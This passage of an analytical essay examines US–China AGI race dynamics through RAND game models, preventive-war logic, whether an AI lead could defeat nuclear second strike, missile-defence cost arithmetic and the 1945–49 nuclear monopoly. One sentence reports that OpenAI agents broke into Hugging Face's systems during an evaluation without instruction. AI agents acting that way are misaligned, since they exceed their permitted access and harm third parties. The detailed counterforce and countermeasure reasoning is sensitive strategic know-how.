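Which of these games applies therefore depends partly on how much political control a lead would bring. Racing alone might be worth more than mutual restraint if a lone winner could impose its terms on everyone else. Restraint would be easier to justify if rivals could still refuse the winner's demands, because winning would then be worth less.

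*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes the switch between the two games explicit. In this RAND model, each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both also suffer a shared loss *c* when AGI arrives, because accelerated development is more dangerous.

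A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, accelerating alone brings a gain of 20.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 30 |
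|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for the faster country, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster country, 10 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

A country does better by accelerating alone than by joining its rival in restraint if the shared loss is 10, but worse if it is 30. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will suffer the shared loss anyway.

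In this model's terms, Katzke and Futerman claim that *c* is large. They have a good reason, since a more powerful AI would be more dangerous if its makers lost control of it. But it would also be a bigger prize. If *A* − *B* tripled to 240 in the example, the gain from accelerating alone would be 60, and a shared cost of 50 would no longer prevent a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and stick to it until AGI arrives, receiving smaller benefits from AI in the meantime. With the shared cost at 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable only if the baseline pace brings at least 1.1 more of these benefits per round than accelerating alone. If the chance of AGI rises to 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 10. Faster development would normally bring more benefits in the meantime, so this condition is hard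 to meet, and it gets harder as AGI seems closer. Countries that can change pace may do better by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side does, but they must be able to detect cheating.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends another RAND model to risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these risks could make cooperation possible.

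In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that is falling behind cannot attack. They count conflict between great powers among the losses both countries share, but these losses occur only when AGI arrives, whereas a preventive attack would come earlier and might stop AGI from arriving at all. The model also treats the countries as equals. It is therefore more useful for understanding why both might race than for predicting how China would respond to an American lead.

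### Making an early attack less attractive

Other RAND researchers want the United States to prepare for a dangerous transition whatever the pace of the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster and keep options open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

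Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is similar but gives diplomacy a larger role. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks. He thinks this is feasible because he expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one side could impose its will.

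Whether resilience prevents war depends on which side has it. If the lagging state can withstand the leader's new weapons, it has less to fear from the lead and less reason to attack early. If the leader protects its data centres, sabotage becomes harder, but the rival is no less afraid of what those centres will produce. The rival might give up, or it might attack before the protection is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about such an attack, so they want data centres to remain vulnerable. Rideout would be safest if both sides became more resilient at about the same speed, but a leader hoping to impose terms on its rival would have little reason to help that rival become more resilient.

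### Bargaining over the pace of AI

Dario Amodei proposed another solution in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators even if its competitors didn't, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's earlier plans focused on a coalition of democracies with a clear military advantage, whereas limiting the pace would require help from the rivals that coalition was meant to outcompete.

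Others rejected the idea of a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord deals more with how companies supervise their AI than with how fast they develop it.

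RAND's game shows both the appeal of Amodei's proposal and its main weakness. If American companies slowed down together, none would fear losing to another, but they could still lose to Chinese companies. Evaluators could tell Washington whether the companies were keeping their promises, but Beijing would want evidence it could check itself, and Washington would want the same from China.

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In its statement the next day, Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These arrangements let the U.S. and Chinese governments communicate but set no limit on how fast either could develop AI. In November, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad, which from Beijing's point of view could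 make the American lead grow faster.

A channel for discussing incidents could still prevent a misunderstanding. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, without being instructed to. If agents like these had attacked a Chinese data centre, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for American sabotage. The channel would be less useful for a commitment problem, because China might understand American plans and still fear them.

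### Why a false belief can be enough

A rival decides whether to attack based on how strong it expects the leader to become, and it may be wrong. In Fearon's model, *q* must be the declining side's estimate, since nobody can observe the future balance of power. Suppose the two sides are equal now, with *d* still at 0.9 and the war cost at 2. Next period the leader will either be certain to win a war or be no stronger than before. The rival prefers to fight now if it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above about 26 per cent, even if such a lead is in fact impossible.

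Experts' estimates of the chance of a decisive advantage differ enough to change whether a rival in the example would fight. A rival that shared Delaney's view that such an advantage is more likely than not would prefer to fight at any war cost below about 3.2. One that agreed with his sceptical reader would not fight even at a war cost of zero.

The leading state can't easily correct a rival's exaggerated fear of its AI programme, because it would have reason to play the programme down whether or not it was about to succeed. Its leaders may also exaggerate the advantage to impress voters, investors or the rival itself. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Katzke and Futerman think Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives Russia and China clear reason to worry. If China concludes that Washington believes in a decisive lead, it may expect extreme demands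 even if it doubts the lead is real.

The American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by arguing that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Saddam had denied having such weapons, but he had also obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had them. The case shows that a false belief can contribute to a preventive war. But Iraq was far weaker than the United States, so the case does not show that a government would act on such a belief against a nuclear power.

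RAND's crisis exercises, in which participants advise a simulated American government, provide a little evidence about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage tended to favour a more aggressive response. But participants don't have to live with the results of a war, and aggressive people may also be more inclined to believe in such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could also make a government quicker to use force in a crisis.

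Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect to fall suddenly and badly behind. That expectation may be helping to keep the peace for now, but they could change their minds quickly if AI systems began to improve themselves in an obvious way. Amodei wrote in his September essay that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry."

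## Whether an AI lead could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation

A rival that can neither stop nor match the leader's AI programme still has its nuclear weapons. If enough of them would survive any attack, they limit what the leader can demand, however large its lead becomes. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove that limit by making a disarming strike possible.

### How a weaker state can hold out

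A secure second strike doesn't make every nuclear threat believable, because a government that fired its missiles over a minor dispute would invite its own destruction. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how a state can still pressure a rival with a "threat that leaves something to chance". It can put its forces on alert or start a small war, and each step slightly raises the chance of a nuclear war that neither side wants. The side willing to tolerate more of this risk tends to win. Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military superiority had lost most of its value between nuclear powers, because even the winner of a war could no longer protect its own cities.

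Suppose that, compared with backing down, a side gains *v* by getting its way and loses *n* in a nuclear war. It does better to stand firm as long as the chance of war is below *v*/(*v* + *n*). Let *n* be 99 for both sides. A leader that values its demand at 1 will stand firm only while the risk is below 1 per cent. A target that values refusing the demand at 33 will hold out until the risk reaches 25 per cent. The target can therefore raise the risk to 5 per cent and expect the leader to give way. A richer economy or a better army doesn't help the leader unless it changes *v* or *n* for one of the sides.

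Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state values highly. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake to risk a nuclear exchange. They expect a nuclear power that lost the AI race to keep the ability to defend its own territory but lose much of its influence elsewhere. If China led, for example, the United States could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

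An AI leader could therefore gain a good deal while its rival's arsenal remained intact. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, suggests that the leader could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear risk. But it would be hard to tell which demand would provoke a violent reaction, since a ruler may tolerate a lot and then lash out over something minor.

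### Finding and destroying every weapon

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways to remove the threat of retaliation. The leading state could destroy all its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept whatever survived. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable. Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* and a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He thinks a state with a large AI lead could combine all three methods by the mid-2030s, with each making up for the others' failures.

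Submarines are the hardest targets. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. AI could pick out faint traces of a submarine by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale thinks that satellites could occasionally reveal a submarine's position, but that only underwater drones could follow it continuously.

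The defender can jam the attacker's sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in protected waters near home. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to destroy every one. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. He also notes that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

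Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which can hide under bridges and in tunnels. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that states have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening and hiding them, and that accurate missiles and better sensors are undermining both methods. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for trucks. Even if it couldn't find every truck, it could shrink the area an attacker had to bomb.

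Pimpale considers mobile launchers the part of the problem that AI is most likely to solve. But he estimates that within weeks or months, a defender could cover remote roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric, which would block the view of satellites that use radar or ordinary cameras. The attacker might then look for exhaust fumes, and the defender might switch to electric trucks. Each round costs the defender money, but its first countermeasures don't require advanced AI.

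Silos don't move, so the attacker knows where they are. More accurate missiles could destroy them with much smaller warheads, which would spread less fallout. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks greater precision could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one, though it would not make retaliation any less likely.

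The defender can protect its silo missiles by preparing to launch them as soon as its sensors detect an attack. This is dangerous because sensors can give false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* credits the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, with judging that the system had malfunctioned. A government that feared a disarming strike would have less time for that kind of judgement.

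Pimpale's scenario is most plausible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and most mobile launchers are in their garrisons. The attacker then has to find only a few submarines at sea. Lieber and Press used a similar scenario in 2006 and calculated that a surprise American attack would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons, though Pimpale says their model made several optimistic assumptions. A leader that had just issued an ultimatum could not count on its rival being unprepared, so this kind of attack is a poor basis for coercion.

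### Disabling command and communications

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire instead of finding every weapon. AI could most plausibly help through cyberattacks, and Winter-Levy accepts that nuclear command networks probably have exploitable weaknesses.

Nuclear command and communications networks are built to survive damage. The American one has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy. Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure a launch order went out even if its leaders were dead.

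An attacker would also have to stay hidden inside the networks until the strike. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it might conclude an attack was about to begin. A cyberattack is therefore more useful for delaying retaliation, to give the attacker more time to find submarines and launchers. Pimpale himself thinks hackers are unlikely to disable a warning system outright, though they might make its operators doubt what it showed.

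### The arithmetic of certainty

A disarming strike has to succeed against every weapon, and a small chance of failure for each one adds up quickly. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. The chance that none survives is that probability raised to the 300th power.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that none survives | Average number that survive |
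|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 0.03 |

To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.997 per cent against each.

Missile defence makes it easier to prevent retaliation. If the strike destroys 99 per cent of the warheads and interceptors stop 90 per cent of the rest, each warhead has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. The chance that no warhead gets through rises from 5 per cent without interceptors to 74 per cent with them. This is why Pimpale says missile defence "makes the whole scheme viable".

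In reality, several warheads share a submarine or a missile, so they tend to survive or be destroyed together. If the 300 warheads were on 30 launchers with ten each, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it would have a 74 per cent chance of destroying them all. But if it missed even one, at least ten warheads would survive.

Mistakes that affect the whole attack are more worrying for the attacker. Suppose its planners believe they have a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival's decoys have fooled the AI system that chose the targets. If they have, the chance of destroying each warhead is really 90 per cent. The chance of destroying every warhead is then about 87 per cent instead of 97, and if the decoys have worked, about 30 warheads survive. More accurate missiles couldn't raise the chance of destroying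 them all above 90 per cent while this doubt remains.

If Geist is right that AI will make deception more effective, such mistakes will become more likely. The rival has a strong incentive to feed false data to the attacker's sensors, and the attacker may not discover the deception until the surviving missiles have been launched.

The attacker can't remove these doubts with a full test. It can test its missiles, sensors and software separately, but it can't practise sinking all its rival's submarines at once, and breaking into the real command network might look like the start of a war. It would have to rely on simulations, which are only as accurate as its knowledge of a very secret system. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To order a strike, the president would have to believe the claim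 and accept that the country's cities could be destroyed if it were wrong.

### Could interceptors become cheaper than missiles?

Missile defence has always cost more than attack. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival would have to spend ten times as much as the defender.

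The United States is far from being able to block a retaliatory strike with missile defences. It has 44 interceptors meant to stop intercontinental missiles, and each has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96 per cent, if the failures were independent, but would use up the whole stock on 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 per cent.

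Pimpale proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles shortly after launch, before they could release warheads and decoys. He thinks this could cost about $20 billion, assuming each one-tonne interceptor costs $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch.

Both prices are far below present ones. Launching a tonne on a Falcon 9 costs about $1.6 million, so he assumes a sixteenfold fall, which he attributes to reusable rockets. A 1988 US government estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an earlier plan of this kind, works out at between $0.88 million and $1.47 million per interceptor in today's money. He assumes that mass production and AI would cut this by a factor of about nine to 15.

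Pimpale's evidence for the effect of AI comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made both of these free, 31 to 51 per cent of the present spending would remain, a twofold or threefold saving. For a tenfold saving, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that components are expensive partly because of the research and testing behind them. A device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but only if work becomes cheaper throughout the supply chain.

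The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for the US Congress, has studied a similar constellation in its estimate for Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO estimates that 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten targets at once. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the interceptors account for 70 per cent of acquisition costs of just over $1 trillion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that the atmosphere would drag the satellites down within about five years. The United States would therefore need four sets over 20 years, at roughly $175 billion each.

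The number of interceptors matters as much as their price. An orbiting interceptor can stop a missile only if it is nearby, so most of the constellation is too far away at any moment. *The "Golden Dome"*, a presentation at a meeting of the American Physical Society, estimates that the United States would need 4,000 interceptors to stop one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 to stop ten launched together. Both figures allow only 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Pimpale uses a higher figure, 10,000 interceptors per missile.

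| Assumptions | Interceptors for ten missiles | Cost of one set | Cost of stopping one more missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's numbers and prices | 100,000 | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Pimpale's numbers, today's launch price and the 1988 production estimate | 100,000 | $250–310 billion | $25–31 billion |
| The physicists' numbers, Pimpale's prices | 40,000 | $8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| CBO | 7,800 | About $175 billion | About $17.5 billion |

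The last column assumes that the missiles come from the same area and that the constellation has to grow in proportion to their number.

The CBO's figure is about nine times Pimpale's, so his $20 billion is roughly what one would expect if AI and cheaper rockets cut costs tenfold. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, also rejects the high estimates. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports his complaint that outsiders simply multiply the cost of older systems. But Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that he has told Congress the space-based interceptors might not be in the final design.

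Even at Pimpale's prices, stopping one more missile from the same place costs $2 billion, far more than the missile itself. His example of a $100,000 interceptor and a $1 million missile leaves out the thousands of interceptors that are elsewhere when the missile is launched. His argument can still work if the first strike is very effective. If a missile and its launcher cost $50 million and the attacker destroys 90 per cent of them before launch, the rival has to spend $500 million for each survivor, which is still less than $2 billion. If the attacker destroys 99 per cent, each survivor costs the rival $5 billion. Stopping another missile becomes cheaper than adding a survivor when the first strike destroys more than 97.5 per cent. This calculation somewhat understates Pimpale's case, because the constellation can more easily handle surviving missiles that are widely separated. But cheap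 interceptors can't make up for a mediocre first strike, and a submarine could fire ten or more missiles from one place within minutes.

Pimpale would add ground-based interceptors to attack warheads during their flight through space. He expects the price of each to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, and thinks hundreds could defeat 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. Decoys are the main difficulty, because in space a light balloon travels just like a heavy warhead. To tell them apart, he suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse to see which ones move. Physicists are much less optimistic about intercepting warheads in space. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the current system can't be expected to cope with more than the simplest attacks within 15 years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. If AI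 compressed decades of research into a few years, that forecast could prove too pessimistic.

### What the weaker side could do in reply

A large missile defence is impossible to hide, and Pimpale expects it to take three to five years to build. In that time the rival could build more missiles, add decoys or prepare to attack the satellites. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) conclude in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures to space-based interceptors. Pimpale accepts that a larger arsenal would work at first, but expects the leader to overcome each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce new ones.

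The rival could also stop relying on missiles. Russia says it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and attack a coast. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon is a serious threat, because it can reach only coastal targets and the sensors that found the submarines could find it too. His argument doesn't apply to nuclear devices that a state could smuggle into its enemy's territory in advance, much as Ukraine did with drones before attacking Russian airfields in 2025.

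At the extreme, a state could threaten to set off a large stockpile of bombs on its own territory. Goldstein and Salib suggest that this could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities and forests cools the climate, and that no missile defence could prevent it. Pimpale thinks bombs designed to produce as much fallout as possible would do far more harm to the state that used them than to a distant enemy, but might still kill enough people to deter. The harm to the state itself makes the threat hard to believe, unless its government expects to be destroyed anyway.

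Many of these measures would make an accidental war more likely. A government that feared losing its leaders in a sudden attack might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are more likely to take such risks, and to automate nuclear decisions, when they doubt that their weapons would survive. A state that led in AI could therefore make itself less safe by threatening its rival's arsenal, even if it never intended to attack.

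### Does it matter if only a few weapons survive?

Strategists disagree about the value of an attack that destroys most but not all of a rival's arsenal. Most academic theorists of mutual assured destruction consider it nearly worthless. If 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the catastrophe would still be worse than any the United States has suffered. On this view, the attack in the table that destroys 99 per cent of the warheads is a failure, because there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one survives.

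Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think the ability to limit damage gives a state leverage before any war. If a rival believes the United States would suffer less from a nuclear exchange, it has more reason to take American threats seriously.

The earlier example of a contest in risk helps show when this is true. The leader would stand firm up to a 1 per cent risk of war and the target up to 25 per cent. If the leader cut its own expected losses from 99 to 9, it would tolerate a 10 per cent risk and still lose the contest. It would outlast the target only if it cut them to below 3, a reduction of about 97 per cent. If both sides valued the issue at 1, however, halving the leader's losses would make it more willing than the target to risk war.

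Damage limitation is therefore most useful in disputes where the two sides have similar stakes, such as one over a distant third country. It gives much less leverage over a demand that threatens a government's survival. But the numbers apply only if leaders treat losing 20 cities as ten times as bad as losing two. If a president regards the loss of even one city as unacceptable, reducing the loss from 20 cities to two changes little. Winter-Levy notes that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question and very hard to settle in advance.

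### What a fast takeoff would change

Most of the countermeasures depend on the rival having time to use them. In a fast takeoff, such as Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, the leader might advance faster than its rival could adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that the rival's weapons could then be vulnerable for a time.

The danger is greatest when the leader needs only better software. An AI system might suddenly be able to find mobile launchers in satellite images that the United States already collects, and China might not know that anything had changed. New sensors throughout the ocean or thousands of interceptors in orbit would take time to build and be much easier to notice.

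Some obstacles would remain however fast the research went. Sound would still travel badly through a noisy ocean, and Geist argues that some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer. Armed forces would need to test the new systems and change their plans. A president would also have to decide to use them, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. A fast takeoff might make that decision harder, since there would be less time to check a capability that might soon disappear.

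A leader that wants political concessions also has to decide whether to reveal its capability. If it prepares a disarming strike in secret, which Pimpale calls the covert approach, it can benefit only by attacking. A public build-up might persuade the rival to surrender without a war, but it would give the rival time to disperse its launchers and send its submarines to sea.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* allows for fast AI progress but still concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent. China has its own AI industry, which it could use to protect its weapons, and as long as the United States was unsure of success, China would have time to improve them. The essay is more pessimistic about states without advanced AI. It predicts that small nuclear powers would be easier to disarm, and that Russia would keep a large arsenal while its economy and conventional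 forces became obsolete. Russia might then lose its influence even without a nuclear attack, unless another country, such as China, supplied it with computing power and advanced models.

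## What nuclear monopoly and superiority bought the states that had them

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest precedent for a sudden technological lead over another great power, and it was close to the position that Aschenbrenner expects a leader in superintelligence to reach. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. For those 49 months, no rival could respond to an American nuclear attack with nuclear weapons of its own.

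### How strong the monopoly was

The American government kept the size of its arsenal secret for decades. In 1982 the historian David Alan Rosenberg published official counts for 1945 to 1948, and the Energy Department later released the figure for 1949.

| Year | American bombs | Means of delivery | Main disputes with the Soviet Union | What the United States obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | One group of specially modified B-29 bombers | Governments of Romania and Bulgaria | Token changes |
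| 1946 | 9 | The same group | Soviet troops in Iran; control of atomic energy | Soviet withdrawal from Iran; no atomic agreement |
| 1947 | 13 | The same group | Germany; control of atomic energy | No agreement on either |
| 1948 | 50 | About 30 modified B-29s | Soviet blockade of West Berlin | No end to the blockade that year |
| 1949 | 170 | A larger force, including the new B-50 and B-36 | The same blockade | End of the blockade |

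Even these few bombs weren't ready for use. Each weighed about four and a half tonnes, and Rosenberg found that a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that the supply of bombs was very small and that none was assembled. The B-29 couldn't fly from the United States to most Soviet cities and back, so an attack would have needed bases in Britain or elsewhere.

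The US nuclear arsenal became large only as the country's monopoly was ending. An AI leader could have the same timing problem if it needed years to turn better models into weapons.

### What Washington asked for and what it got

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet government easier to deal with. He wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which the Red Army occupied. He made no threat, although he and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The meeting ended without agreement. In December Stalin agreed to add two opposition politicians to the Romanian government, and the United States recognised it soon afterwards. By the end of 1947 communists controlled both countries.

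That December, Stalin told his colleagues that they would get nothing from Britain and the United States if they gave in to intimidation. The bomb may have made him more stubborn, because he expected any concession to bring further demands, as the Finns had when they faced his demands in 1939.

Stalin gave way on two smaller matters in August 1945. Less than three weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Bulgarian authorities postponed an election following American and British protests. Stalin also cancelled a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido after Truman refused to let Soviet troops occupy part of it. The bomb may have contributed to both decisions. But the Bulgarian election went ahead in November without the opposition, and a landing on Hokkaido would have risked a clash with American forces even without the bomb.

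Iran looks more like a success. Soviet troops occupied northern Iran during the war and stayed past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946. The United States protested, and Iran complained to the United Nations Security Council. Later that month Moscow announced that the troops would leave, and they had gone by May. In 1952 Truman claimed he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but his staff corrected him within hours, and historians have found no such message. Iran had also offered Stalin a share in a joint oil company. The Iranian parliament rejected the deal in 1947, after the troops had left.

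The boldest American proposal of these years was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous part of atomic energy production, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the controls were working.

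Molotov's deputy, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

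The Baruch Plan is the nearest historical equivalent to a demand that a rival halt its AI programme. It was more generous than most such demands would be, since the United States offered to give up its own weapons. Better assurances might not have won Soviet agreement, because Stalin had already ordered a rapid effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and probably wanted one whatever the Americans promised.

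In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin, hoping to reverse a currency reform and prevent the creation of a West German state. The American nuclear monopoly didn't deter it from starting the crisis. Truman rejected a proposal to force a way through with an armed convoy and supplied the city by air. He also sent 60 B-29s to Britain, none of which could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union didn't shoot down the transport planes, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949. In return, the Western powers ended their own restrictions on trade with the Soviet zone and agreed to another meeting of foreign ministers.

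The bomb may have helped protect the Berlin airlift, but that would be deterrence. The airlift made the blockade useless, so Stalin had a good reason to end it even without a nuclear threat.

### Why the monopoly brought so little

The small arsenal is a good explanation for 1946, when the United States had nine unassembled bombs, but a less convincing one for 1949. Even then, American officers doubted that the bomb could win a war by itself. A committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded in May 1949 that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. The committee didn't expect the attacks to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

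That army let Stalin threaten Western Europe in return. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million by mid-1947, while its planners credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later showed that many of those divisions were far below full strength. But American leaders acted on the original estimate, and they expected to lose most of Western Europe in the first months of a war.

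Moral and political concerns also restrained American leaders. In July 1948 Truman told advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and that they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Still, Truman had already used the bomb twice and was prepared to use it again if the Soviet Union attacked.

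Stalin had reason to doubt that the Americans would use atomic bombs over a limited dispute. He told a British journalist in September 1946 that the bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but couldn't decide wars, and that the American monopoly wouldn't last. He would have said this even if he was afraid, but his spies had given him information about American bomb production, and his conduct over Berlin suggests he thought he could apply pressure without provoking an attack.

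All these explanations help account for the most basic one, that the United States hardly tried to coerce the Soviet Union. Neither of the two most careful lists of coercive threats, which the next part describes, contains an American threat against the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949. Washington made proposals and protests, and sometimes hoped that the bomb would add weight to them. The period is therefore good evidence that a large lead doesn't produce political control automatically, but poor evidence about what Stalin would have done if Truman had given him a deadline and intended to enforce it.

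### What the statistics show

Sechser and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined the wider record in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion. They used Sechser's data on compellent threats, which cover 242 pairs of challenger and target, 49 of them with a nuclear-armed challenger. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

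Nuclear challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and non-nuclear challengers 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases. Adjusting for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes and other influences gives estimated rates of 29 per cent for nuclear challengers and 41 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The data therefore suggest that nuclear weapons don't help a challenger, but not that they harm it.

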